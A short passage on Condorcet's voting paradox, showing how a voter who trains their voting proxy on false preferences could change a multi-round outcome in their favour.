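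In Condorcet's example, suppose A wins the first tie, so C is the final winner. The person who ranks the options A, B, C gets their last choice. If they had trained their proxy to prefer B, B would have won the first round by two votes to one and kept winning. Every proxy would have voted as designed, but one would have represented false preferences.
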